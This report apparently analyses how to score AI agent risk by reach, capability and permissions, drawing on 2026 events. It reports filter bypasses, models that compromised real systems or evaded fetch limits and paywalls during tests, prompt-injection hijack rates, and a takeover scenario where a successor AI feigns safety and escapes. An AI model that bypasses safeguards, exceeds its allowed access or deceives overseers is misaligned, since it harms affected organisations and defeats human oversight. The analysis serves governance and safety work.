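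EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year's AI Push* reports that, according to co-CEO Yi He, some employee permissions had become looser during the company's AI push in 2026. Binance now plans to limit employees to the information they need for their jobs. A risk assessment of an agent would normally leave out employees' permissions, so a company that loosens them to make room for agents increases its risk even if every agent gets a low risk score.

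If this tool was an ordinary assistant that could look up internal information and run routine jobs for engineers, lowering it from A3 to A1 on ExxonMobil's scale might have slowed the attackers but would hardly have stopped them. The lower levels on that scale all rely on a person to start, supervise or approve the agent's work, and someone who has taken over an employee's computer can do all of that in the employee's place. Osogami's limit has the same weakness, because the intruder can act as the person who lets the agent continue.

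Segal calls this the first large incident in the public record to raise the question of what attackers can do with a victim's own AI tools, so a team using GovTech's method in September would have had to guess how likely it was. The team might have scored the risk 5 for impact but only 2 for likelihood, which is below the minimum in both of Khoo and colleagues' examples.

The Cloud Security Alliance's definitions fit the case better. Assessors using them should raise criticality for anything involved in payments or code deployment, and give a high impact score if an intruder could move from the tool to many other systems. A careful assessor might choose 3 for criticality, 2 for autonomy, 3 for permissions and 3 for impact, which multiply to 54 out of a possible 81. An assessor who saw the tool only as a handy office assistant might choose 1, 2, 2 and 1, which multiply to 4. The result depends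 on whether the assessor has traced what the tool connects to.

IMDA's most relevant safeguard is human approval when an agent behaves unusually, such as by opening a system outside its normal work. That approval could stop an intruder only if it came from someone other than the user. Requiring a second person to approve any request that extends access to a colleague's computer would add little work, since such requests should be rare. It would also have made sense however capable the model was and however few people used it.

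### The same agent in thousands of companies

Apart from the proposals for regulators, these schemes have each organisation rate its own deployment. The autonomy ExxonMobil allows an agent, for example, depends on how much accountability the company is prepared to accept. This is reasonable for the company, but it misses harm that builds up across many companies.

If 5,000 companies use the same supplier's agent, one flaw could make it fail in all of them at once. Each company's own assessment would look the same as if the failures were independent, and each could honestly call the risk acceptable.

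Some of the schemes partly address this problem. The Cloud Security Alliance tells buyers to raise a supplier's score if they would have no realistic substitute for it, or if an attack could spread through shared models. This protects the buyer but doesn't show how many others have bought the same agent. IMDA warns that agents from different organisations can affect one another in ways that are hard to test in advance. For example, pricing agents that watch each other's prices might settle on higher ones without being told to collude.

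Only the supplier or a regulator can add up an agent's total reach across deployers. Individuals who give a personal agent access to their bank account are even less able to do this than organisations are, because they have no governance team to score anything. Osogami's filings to a regulator would be a natural place to collect the figure, but they cover only the permitted actions, the limit on their length and the evidence of safety. They would also need to include how many organisations the agent is meant to serve and how many copies are meant to run.

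## What happened when one model was released to the public and to vetted users?

The developer of an AI model decides who gets access to it. In June 2026, Anthropic released a single model as Claude Fable 5 for the public and as Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of vetted organisations. Both have the same capability, but Mythos 5 reached about 200 organisations, while Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* puts Fable 5's reach at hundreds of millions of people. This is probably the closest thing to an experiment on reach so far, though the two groups differ in more than size.

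### From 50 partners to the public

The first model of this class was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. It is a general-purpose model, but it is good enough with code to find and exploit flaws in software. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* mentions a test in which Mythos took 31 minutes to write a working attack on a previously disclosed Windows flaw.

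Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic's page for the programme, lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it would add about 150 organisations to the first roughly 50. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the early partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The new organisations came from over 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

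In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, and that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built them yet. A week later, it released Fable 5 to the public and said the model's safeguards were robust enough. Anthropic had been working on them for months, so the first statement may simply have been cautious, but a week is an uncomfortably short time between two such different judgements.

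Anthropic has kept the two forms in later versions, releasing 5.1 in September and 5.2 on 9 November. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable 5.2, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2.

### The safeguards on each side

Fable's main protection is a set of misuse filters, separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests. According to SC Media, the first stage screens the model's internal activity for signs of misuse, and the second makes the final decision on anything the first flags. If the filters block a request to Fable 5, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user. The filters cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing model).

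Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power station, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual uses, such as breaking into a system to test its security, are routine for some professionals but look just like an attack. Low-risk dual uses help defence more than attack, and benign uses include debugging and installing patches. Anthropic wants its filters to block everything in the first two groups. The filters also block a large share of the third as a safety margin, which Anthropic made wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

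The model has two forms because of the high-risk group. If someone asks for help breaking into a company's network, the request can read the same whether or not the company has hired them to do it. A filter that checks only the request must therefore block both authorized and unauthorized users. Vetting supplies some of the missing information, and Anthropic expects to keep blocking such requests on Fable until it can better limit this help to people it trusts.

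These were the arrangements at the June launch, including a planned programme for biologists:

| Safeguard | Public | Glasswing partners | Selected biologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity filter | on | lifted | on |
| Biology and chemistry filter | on | on | lifted |
| Vetting before access | no | yes | yes |
| 30-day storage of requests and answers | yes | yes | yes |

The storage rule depends only on a model's capability. Anthropic applied it to everyone who used a model of this class, because some attacks are visible only across many requests. The company promised not to train models on the stored data, to log every time a person looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

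For the strict cybersecurity filter alone, Anthropic in effect used an AND rule, applying the filter only when a highly capable model was open to people it had not vetted. Opus 4.8 was open to the same public with a narrower safety margin, and Glasswing partners had the stronger model without the filter. An AND rule is a poor main trigger, but it does less damage here because other safeguards cover the cases it leaves out.

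Anthropic seems to have considered the purpose and trustworthiness of Mythos users, as well as their small number, when it lifted the filter. The biologists are also a small group, but they keep the cybersecurity filter because their work doesn't require hacking. Anthropic probably wouldn't have lifted the filter for 200 organisations picked at random. And when it quadrupled the number of partners, it announced no tighter filters.

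Greater criticality seems to be a reason for looser filters in this case. Anthropic estimates that for most of the new Glasswing partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. It gave these partners the loosest filters because they urgently need to find their own flaws before attackers do. A scheme that tightened every safeguard with criticality would have given them the strictest. A breadth score therefore needs to distinguish between an agent that can change a critical system and one that only looks for its weaknesses, although a thief could use the second to prepare an attack.

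### What the filters cost and how well they held

At launch, Anthropic reported that less than 5% of Fable sessions involved a switch to the weaker model. Most of those sessions were probably harmless. Suppose there are ten million sessions a day, 5% of them trigger the filters, and one session in 10,000 is malicious. The filters then affect 500,000 sessions, at most 1,000 of which are malicious, so at least 99.8% of the affected sessions are harmless.

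An average also doesn't show how unevenly the filters affect users. Someone who uses Fable to edit essays may never trigger one, but at launch a biologist got the weaker model for most questions about biology or chemistry. Anthropic has since narrowed the biology filter.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a more direct measure of how much the safeguards reduce performance. It reports scores for both forms of version 5.2 on a test of scientific research by agents. Fable, with its safeguards on, scored 74.6%, and Mythos scored 75.3%. The 0.7-point loss is small, but researchers whose whole project falls in a filtered field would lose much more.

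The storage rule also had a drawback, because some businesses don't want a supplier to keep their data. Anthropic is preparing a system that monitors requests automatically while the data stays in the customer's own storage. Until that is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 without the 30-day storage, so the rule is looser than it was in June even though the model is more capable.

Before the June launch, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for ways around the filters. In more than 1,000 hours, they found no universal bypass, meaning a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. Another outside tester tried harmful cybersecurity requests with and without 30 publicly known bypass techniques, and Fable complied with none of the requests. This test used only single requests, but an attacker can spread an attack over a long conversation. The UK's AI Security Institute made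 some progress towards a universal bypass in a short first round of testing. Anthropic concluded in its safety report, quoted by SC Media, that breaking the cybersecurity filters is extremely difficult but not impossible.

None of these results count real attacks, so we don't know how much misuse the filters have prevented. But a rough calculation shows how effective they would have to be to bring Fable's expected harm down to that of Mythos. If 10,000 employees of the partner organisations used Mythos and one in 100,000 were malicious, the expected number of malicious users would be 0.1. If 200 million people used Fable and one in 10,000 were malicious, it would be 20,000. Assuming all malicious users would be equally dangerous without filters, Fable's filters would have to stop all but one in 200,000 of them. Filters that stopped 99% would let 200 through.

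A 1,000-hour test cannot establish a failure rate of one in 200,000. But Anthropic doesn't rely on filters alone. It aims to make bypasses slow and expensive enough that it can detect and shut them down before anyone uses them on a large scale. This is another reason to store the data, and it makes how fast Anthropic responds almost as important as how strong the filter is.

### The suspension in June

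On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from using either model. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's filters. The researchers used it to get the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws when the company gave them the same tasks. Every model the company tested, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

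Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it had some outside support. According to Techzine, the security researcher Katie Moussouris, who says she was the only outside expert to read the report, denied that it showed any bypass. More than a hundred security experts called for the government to withdraw the order. The government's side is hard to judge because its letter to Anthropic gave no details of its concern.

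Whatever its merits, the order did not account for the difference between the two forms. Glasswing partners already had the model with its cybersecurity filter lifted, so bypassing the filter gave them nothing new. Suspending Mythos makes sense only if the government was worried about foreigners having the capability at all. If it was worried about the filter, it could have asked Anthropic to limit the model to vetted users until the company repaired the filter. Everyone else would still have lost Fable, but the defenders could have continued their work.

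The order also shows a practical limit on safeguards that depend on who the user is. A developer can ask 200 organisations for paperwork, but it can't check the passports of hundreds of millions of people at short notice. If a law may later require the developer to tell users apart in this way, it has to collect the information before launch.

Vetted users got the model back slightly before the public did. On 26 June, the government approved returning Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong.

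The new filter also blocks more harmless requests in routine coding and debugging. If Anthropic's tests are right, it did little to hinder attackers, who could get the same help from other models, but it made Fable less useful to ordinary programmers. This kind of trade does more harm when a model is widely deployed, because tightening a filter affects every user at once.

### A severity score for bypasses

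Part of the trouble in June was that developers and governments had no agreed way to describe how serious a bypass is. Anthropic has since drafted a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It covers bypasses in cybersecurity and scores each one on four measures:

- capability gain, or how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- breadth, or how many different attack tasks it works for
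- ease of weaponisation, or how little effort it takes to turn the bypass into a working attack
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

The assessor adds the scores to get a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the bypass gets level 0. Otherwise, assessors can raise the calculated level but not lower it.

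The combination rule prevents two errors that could arise from simply adding the scores. Without the stop at zero, a well-known, easy trick that unlocks nothing new could score high enough to look serious. The ability to raise the level covers the opposite case, a secret technique that works only once but reveals a devastating flaw in widely used software. A sum would understate the severity of such a bypass because it would score low on breadth and discoverability.

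Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. If a bypass had let a model find the flaw before any other tool could, the bypass would have been severe. If the model did the same thing today, the bypass would get level 0, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell and the attacker would gain nothing.

By this logic, the June bypass would probably also get level 0, if Anthropic's tests were right. That result is convenient for the company that drafted the scale. The principle is still sensible, because blocking what anyone can get elsewhere prevents little harm, but it could lower standards over time. If several developers release models with weak filters, the help those models give becomes "widely available", and bypasses of everyone else's filters then score lower.

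The scale combines capability with breadth, but it measures breadth by the number of tasks, not people. Discoverability comes closer to measuring reach, since anyone can use a published technique. The score doesn't include how many people have access to the model. An equally obscure bypass would therefore get the same level in a model with 200 users as in one with 200 million, unless an assessor chose to raise it. A developer who uses the scale to decide how quickly to respond should add the number of users as a separate factor.

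### OpenAI's three levels of access

OpenAI also gives some users fewer restrictions, but *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access instead of two. Everyone gets GPT-5.5 with the standard safeguards. Verified defenders get the same model with filters that refuse less of their work. A smaller group can use GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version that OpenAI trained mainly to be more permissive, for jobs such as authorised penetration tests. OpenAI did not intend this version to be significantly more capable, so capability again stays roughly constant across the levels.

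In OpenAI's examples, the standard version refuses or offers a safer alternative when a user asks for a working demonstration of a published flaw. The version for verified defenders writes the demonstration but won't try it on a live outside system. GPT-5.5-Cyber will do both.

Users face stricter checks for models with looser filters. Since June, individuals who use the most permissive models have had to protect their accounts with phishing-resistant logins, which make it harder for a thief to get around the vetting by taking over an account. But a strong login shows only who is using the model. OpenAI acknowledges that it also needs to know which systems users are targeting and whether they have permission, and both are harder to check.

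Anthropic chose its first partners for Mythos, mostly organisations behind important software. OpenAI instead wanted legitimate defenders of every size to qualify through objective criteria such as identity checks, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* reported in April 2026 that OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Anthropic has since moved closer to OpenAI's approach by letting organisations apply for Mythos.

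When access depends on objective criteria, any number of people can qualify. If the checks wrongly admit one malicious person for every 10,000 members, a programme with 5,000 members will contain 0.5 malicious users on average, and one with 500,000 will contain 50. The larger programme carries a hundred times the risk, even though its members are just as trustworthy on average. A developer that bases safeguards on trust therefore still has to count its users, and improve its checks or monitoring as the programme grows.

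### The pause on general release

By the end of November, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed some launches because it found that its misuse filters did not yet meet the standard that more capable models require. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, describes several voluntary steps to slow down. Johnson (2026) quotes the essay's passage on releases in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

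The model's capability had increased, but the planned audience had not changed, since Fable was already open to everyone. On one of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7% in September and Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% in November. If a filter lets through one dangerous request in 100,000, each of those requests does more damage when the model is better at hacking. Filters for a public release must therefore improve as capability rises, even if the number of users stays the same.

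Anthropic judged that its existing safeguards were not good enough for the public, and this limited how widely it released the model. Under most schemes, by contrast, a developer first decides how widely to deploy an agent and then looks up the safeguards it needs. A developer that pauses general release can still release a model more narrowly, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April. But waiting also has a drawback. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks argued in June that a capability limited to 200 organisations barely helps defenders elsewhere.

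Amodei also announced tighter limits inside the company, including a trial of a two-week wait before it uses frontier models to train future ones. These limits affect very few users compared with the public release, so the quality of the public filters can't be the reason for them.

Anthropic decides when to end the pause, based on its own judgement of its filters. METR, SecureBio and Accenture now have evaluators inside the company with access similar to employees', and they may be able to tell whether the filters have improved.

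## How should a highly capable agent with few users be treated?

A developer's own staff use a new model, sometimes for months, before the public or any vetted partner gets it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) calls this "internal deployment" once the system is doing useful work only inside the organisation that built it. Even a large developer has far fewer employees than a popular app has users, so any rule that mainly counts users will rank such an agent near the bottom.

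### Few users, wide access

The agent a company uses internally can have fewer safeguards and more access than the one it sells. Public models have filters and are trained to refuse dangerous requests, but researchers inside the company often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. An internal agent may also read the company's private code, change experimental code, start training runs and hand work to other AI systems. Some employees can rewrite its standing instructions, so a malicious or careless employee could cause it to do harm. Customers usually reach a model through an interface that limits and logs what they do.

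Agent A scored 1 for breadth because only a few vetted researchers use it. An internal agent with equally few users might score 1 for reach but 5 for both permissions and criticality. Averaging the three scores gives 3.7, just below the cut-off of 4 in the earlier example, while taking the highest gives 5.

Internal agents also help to build the next model. Kwon and Casper cite a 2025 statement by Amodei that AI generated about 90% of Anthropic's internal code. If an agent with only a few thousand users leaves a subtle flaw in the code that trains its successor, and the successor is released to a hundred million people, the flaw goes with it. The first agent's user count therefore understates how many people its work can affect.

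### Agents that reached outside systems during testing

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had compromised real systems at three organisations during security tests. One of the models was an internal research model that Anthropic did not intend for general release, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The models were supposed to attack practice targets, but a misunderstanding with the testing partner had left the environment connected to the internet. They also ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, which is normal in such tests because the safeguards would hide what a model can do.

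Anthropic later found a fourth case and widened its search to about 481 million transcripts of tests, training and other automated work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports no others as serious. That is about one case per 120 million transcripts, though most of those runs probably had no internet connection, so the rate among connected runs must be higher. The size of the search matters more here than the rate, because it shows that a company can run hundreds of millions of tasks with no public users.

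On 9 October, the company published Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers milder cases of four kinds:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages.

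Some of the cases involved websites of American federal, state and local agencies, and Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency. The company judges that the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins. Outsiders can't easily check that judgement because Anthropic withholds the organisations' names and many details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

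None of this required many users; a single run with web access was enough. An agent that can open a web page can often submit forms on it too, which makes web access easy to underrate as a permission. Kok Tin Gan, who runs the security firm NyxLab, said in PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* that the task is increasingly to govern what authority an agent has and which of its actions need approval.

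The July cases also show a weakness in any score based on permissions. Nobody had authorised those models to use the internet, and their instructions stated that they had no connection. An assessor who relied on the paperwork would have given the tests a low score for permissions. The score also has to account for what the agent can actually reach, and someone has to check this.

### What the law requires for internal use

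Kwon and Casper compared the main American and European rules and bills as they stood in January 2026, and found three gaps.

The most basic question is whether internal use triggers any duties, which is often unclear. The EU's AI Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use. Its Recital 97 treats a model built into such a system as placed on the market, which would cover most models that a developer uses internally. Systems built and used solely for scientific research are exempt, but Kwon and Casper think speeding up commercial model development would not qualify. These boundaries have not been tested.

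Most rules expect a company to assess a finished product before releasing it, but an internal agent may never have a release date. Suppose a developer assesses an agent in January, then trains it on company code and connects it to new tools every day in February. By March the agent may be much more capable, but no new assessment is due if the developer regards each change as minor.

Regulators also lack information. Customers, journalists and outside researchers notice when a public model misbehaves, but they never see an internal one. To show that a law covers a model, an official may need to know how much computation went into it and what it does, but may have no power to demand those facts until the law applies.

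The table compares the four sets of rules. AIREA is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025.

| Rules | Do they cover internal use? | What regulators learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Probably, if the model is part of a system in service | General safety framework and serious incidents; detailed reports once a model is on the market | Provider judges which changes matter |
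| California's SB 53 | Yes, for large developers | Confidential risk summary each quarter; incidents within 15 days | "Extensive" internal use has no definition; no register of developers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, for large developers active in the state | Same summaries; incidents within 72 hours; register of developers | Same missing definition; no protection for whistleblowers |
| AIREA (proposed) | In part, since its ban on non-compliant deployment reaches only external release | Code, data and model weights on request | Officials must already know whom to ask |

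In the European row, the detailed report should also be due if Recital 97 does treat an internal model as placed on the market, but Kwon and Casper expect regulators to receive mainly the general framework.

California and New York go furthest, requiring large developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Developers must also review those assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company. "Extensively" could refer to hours of use, the number of staff using the model or how much the company depends on the results. An agent that rewrites training code all day for twenty users would count as extensively used if the test is how much the company depends on it, but not if the test is the number of staff.

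Kwon and Casper describe several possible triggers but don't choose between them. Some depend on whether the company relies on the agent's work, whether the agent can reach sensitive infrastructure, and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. The first two are close to criticality and permissions. All three fit the risk well, but regulators would have to trust the company's description of the agent. A threshold for the total computation an agent uses while working would be easier to verify and harder to evade. It would also be cruder, since an agent could use as much computation correcting spelling for a year as redesigning a training run for a month.

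Other triggers would require a new assessment after events such as a worrying test result, a connection to a new high-stakes system or a pattern of incidents. All the options need a way to catch companies that don't comply. Kwon and Casper consider whistleblower protection essential, because employees may be the only people who know about a violation. They also suggest that a regulator could restrict a company's public releases until its internal use meets the rules.

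### The case against delaying only public release

Delaying a public release while internal work continues can make the difference between the two larger. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a note that the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, published in mid-2026, argues that this may do more harm than good. It is concerned with an AI taking control, either for goals that no human has or on behalf of a few people. In simplified form, the argument runs as follows:

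1. A developer uses a new AI internally to do AI research, and it builds a more capable successor.
2. The developer releases the successor. If the successor wants to take over and is able to, it does. Otherwise the developer puts it to work on AI research, and the cycle starts again.
3. The disaster would come after a public release, so that seems the natural place to intervene. But the successor's goals depend on the AI that built it, and by then they are already in place.
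4. A last check before release would probably fail. The successor could appear safe in tests or outmanoeuvre the people trying to hold it back, competition would push the developer to release it, and it could escape or someone could steal it.
5. Delaying only the release therefore leaves the cause alone. Meanwhile the developer's best AI pulls further ahead of what everyone else has, society has less time to understand it, power becomes more concentrated, and outsiders can't use it for safety research.

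The author tentatively advises against delaying public release unless the developer also slows development and internal use. The author thinks that giving the model to a few selected partners doesn't solve the problem, because it loses most of the benefits of a full release.

The note concedes that a delay probably reduces deliberate misuse in the near term, though its effect over one to five years is unclear and the author expects it to be harmful in the long run. Biology may deserve different treatment from cybersecurity, because defence is harder in biology and refusing dangerous requests does less harm to defenders. The author also accepts that keeping the public permanently well behind, so that defenders always have better tools, might be the best protection against misuse. But this would be expensive and require great discipline, and a sudden jump in public capability could then catch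 society unprepared.

Perhaps the biggest difficulty for the argument is that competitors can use a released model to speed up their own AI research or train on its answers, which brings dangerous systems closer. The author guesses that the benefits of release outweigh this. Delaying public release might also be a useful first step towards delaying internal use.

Two readers replied to the note. One reached the conclusion already in its subtitle, that developers should delay development and internal deployment. The other asked why the note focuses on takeover by a publicly released AI, when an AI inside the company probably poses a much greater risk. If that reader is right, step 2 is too optimistic, because the AI could attempt a takeover before any release, and safeguards on internal use are even more urgent.

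The argument is a stronger reason to protect internal deployment earlier than to release models sooner. The case for earlier release depends on how much wide access helps society prepare, and the note's main illustration is *AI 2027*, the group's own fictional scenario. The note also lists SB 53 among the laws that may widen the gap, because developers must publish a report before public release. It omits the duties on internal use that Kwon and Casper describe, which tend to narrow the gap, although quarterly summaries probably slow developers very little.

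### Anthropic's 14-day wait

In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models and, as an experiment, adopted a 14-day wait before using each new one to improve future AI. Amodei said the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026).

For legislation, Amodei proposes a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend. It would apply to any frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, and nobody could use the model to make future frontier models more capable until the wait ended. In effect this is an AND rule, which requires high capability and one particular permission, regardless of the number of users. The company could still test the model or give it other work during the wait.

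Anthropic began using its first Mythos model internally on 24 February 2026 and released a model of the same class to the public on 9 June, 105 days later. If the release date had stayed the same, waiting 14 days before internal use would have cut the company's head start in AI research to 91 days, and waiting 90 days would have cut it to 15.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how a waiting period would affect AI progress as a whole. If developers applied a 60-to-90-day wait to every improvement from January 2027, AI that fully automates AI research would arrive about two months later, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work would arrive three and a half to five months later. For a 14-day wait, the estimated delays are about two weeks and four weeks. These are medians from a model with very wide ranges, and Lifland calls the assumption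 that the wait would apply to every improvement generous. A developer could weaken the rule by making many small upgrades, none of them "significantly" more capable.

Lifland welcomes the experiment, partly because it would provide practice, but wants a longer wait. The AI Futures Project would prefer to pause AI research while governments negotiate an international slowdown, but Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable.

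The wait slows a company down. If it produced a new frontier model every two months, a 14-day wait would leave its researchers working with the previous one nearly a quarter of the time. A company that waits alone also loses ground to rivals, which may explain why Anthropic started with 14 days while proposing 60 to 90 for everyone.

### Three designs and their costs

One option is to require minimum safeguards for an agent like A based on its capability, however widely it is deployed. Amodei's proposals are similar. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and the government could block either step. Kwon and Casper's simplest suggestion is also similar. They say companies should have the same safety and security duties for a model used internally as for a comparable model on sale.

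Minimum safeguards are expensive, and having few users does little to reduce the cost. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives some idea of the cost. From April, the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped work on most new product features, after finding that its internal use of autonomous agents had outgrown its ordinary access controls. After the July disclosures, it paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and extended monitoring to most internal use of frontier agents. The computing power OpenAI uses for monitoring suggests that running costs are also high.

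Requiring every public safeguard for a highly capable agent with few users would hinder research. People who test whether a model can break into a network need a version without the filter that blocks such attempts. Monitoring, incident reporting and protection against model theft should be part of the minimum requirements because they still work when the filters are off.

A second design counts permissions and criticality as breadth, whoever the users are. It distinguishes an agent that summarises papers from one that can change the code of the next model, whereas a capability minimum treats them alike. The drawback is that the inventory of permissions needs constant updating, because tools and connections change daily and agents call other agents that have permissions of their own. The July cases show that the written list can also be wrong.

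Assessors of criticality would have to score what a system produces as well as what happens when it fails. If they counted only the harm from failure, a training cluster would score low, because a crashed run mostly wastes money. The greater danger is a run that finishes normally and produces a model with a hidden flaw.

The remaining design treats contained research more lightly, much as drone regulators allow a large aircraft to fly over ground that the operator has cleared. Anthropic now asks outside testers to follow a similar approach when they use unreleased models with reduced safeguards. The filters can stay off, but by default the test runs in a sealed environment with no internet access. Testers should check that the environment is sealed before every evaluation and have the model itself look for ways out under close supervision. A monitor watches each run and stops it if the model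 goes beyond the agreed targets.

The treatment is therefore lighter in only one respect, and the checks take skilled people and time. Containment also makes some useful tests difficult, because a model can behave differently on the live internet. When the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in one test, the model took a series of unauthorised actions. An exemption for "research" would also create a loophole, since a developer can describe most of its internal work that way, so the exemption should depend on whether the containment holds, whatever the project's purpose.

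Containment helps least when an agent works on its own successor, because its output is supposed to leave the sealed environment. The company needs to apply the capability minimum to that agent, score it high for permissions and criticality, and have people who can review its code before the code goes into training. A waiting period gives them time to test the agent first. For a short experiment on a sealed machine, the capability minimum and a verified seal may be enough, even for the company's most capable model.

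## How should a weaker agent with millions of users be treated?

Personal AI agents reached a mass audience in the autumn of 2026. Meta announced its agent, Muse, on 8 September (*Introducing Muse*, 2026) and at first offered it only to adults in the United States, according to SecurityWeek's *Meta Launches Personal AI Agent, Muse, Emphasizes Safety and Privacy*. Muse can order groceries or call customer service for its user, according to ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026). In early October, Cross's *Meta's Muse AI Profiles Users and Non-Users Hourly* (2026) put the number of active users at about 4 million.

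That figure leaves out people who have never signed up. Krištopaitytė (2026) points out in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* that Muse can remember details about its users' friends, relatives and contacts. Those people can't choose its settings or approve what it does.

OpenAI unveiled its personal agents, called Dots, on 29 September. Each has its own cloud computer, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents*. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* says users can connect their apps, choose what the agent may do by itself and pause it at any time. Since 2 December, Dots can also sign in to websites through a password manager, according to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026).

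Dots can hardly be called weaker agents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that they run on GPT-6 Astra, the first model the company has rated Critical in cybersecurity. In the earlier example, they are closer to agent C, which scores high on both capability and breadth, than to the modest agent B, so they need the safeguards for capable models as well as those for mass deployment. But the risks below come from breadth, and would be much the same if Dots ran on a far less capable model.

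### A hundred mistakes a day, or 365,000 at once

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose ten million people each have an agent, and each agent has a one-in-100,000 chance per day of making a mistake that costs its user $200. If the mistakes are independent, about 100 people lose money each day. The standard deviation is only 10, so a day with more than 130 mistakes would be very unusual. Over a year, users lose about $7.3 million to 36,500 mistakes. A support team that can resolve 500 cases a day could easily handle them.

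Now suppose the agents never make this mistake individually, but once every ten years a faulty update causes 365,000 of them to make it on the same day. The average is still 36,500 mistakes and $7.3 million a year. But the support team now needs two years to clear the queue, and someone whose rent money has gone to the wrong account can't wait that long. An assessor who looked only at the average error rate would score both sets of agents the same.

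Even a very weak link between failures matters at this scale. Let N be the number of agents, p the chance that any one of them fails on a given day, and ρ the correlation between the failures of any two. The variance of the daily total is

N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]

With ten million agents and no correlation, the standard deviation is 10. If the correlation ρ is only 0.0001, the standard deviation rises to about 316. In a trial with 1,000 agents, the same correlation would increase the variance by just a tenth, so testers would probably never notice it.

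Agents can fail together because they share a model, an update or a weakness that someone has learned to exploit. One such weakness is indirect prompt injection, in which instructions in a web page or email hijack the agent. In OpenAI's internal tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23% for an earlier model. At that rate, if ten million agents each met one attack, 21,000 would still be hijacked.

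The real number could be lower, because most web pages contain no attack, or much higher, because an attacker doesn't choose attacks at random. Someone who tries a few thousand and finds one that works can put it on a page that millions of agents read. OpenAI expected prompt injection to remain a problem when it updated its browser agent in December 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025).

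### Agents that copy one another

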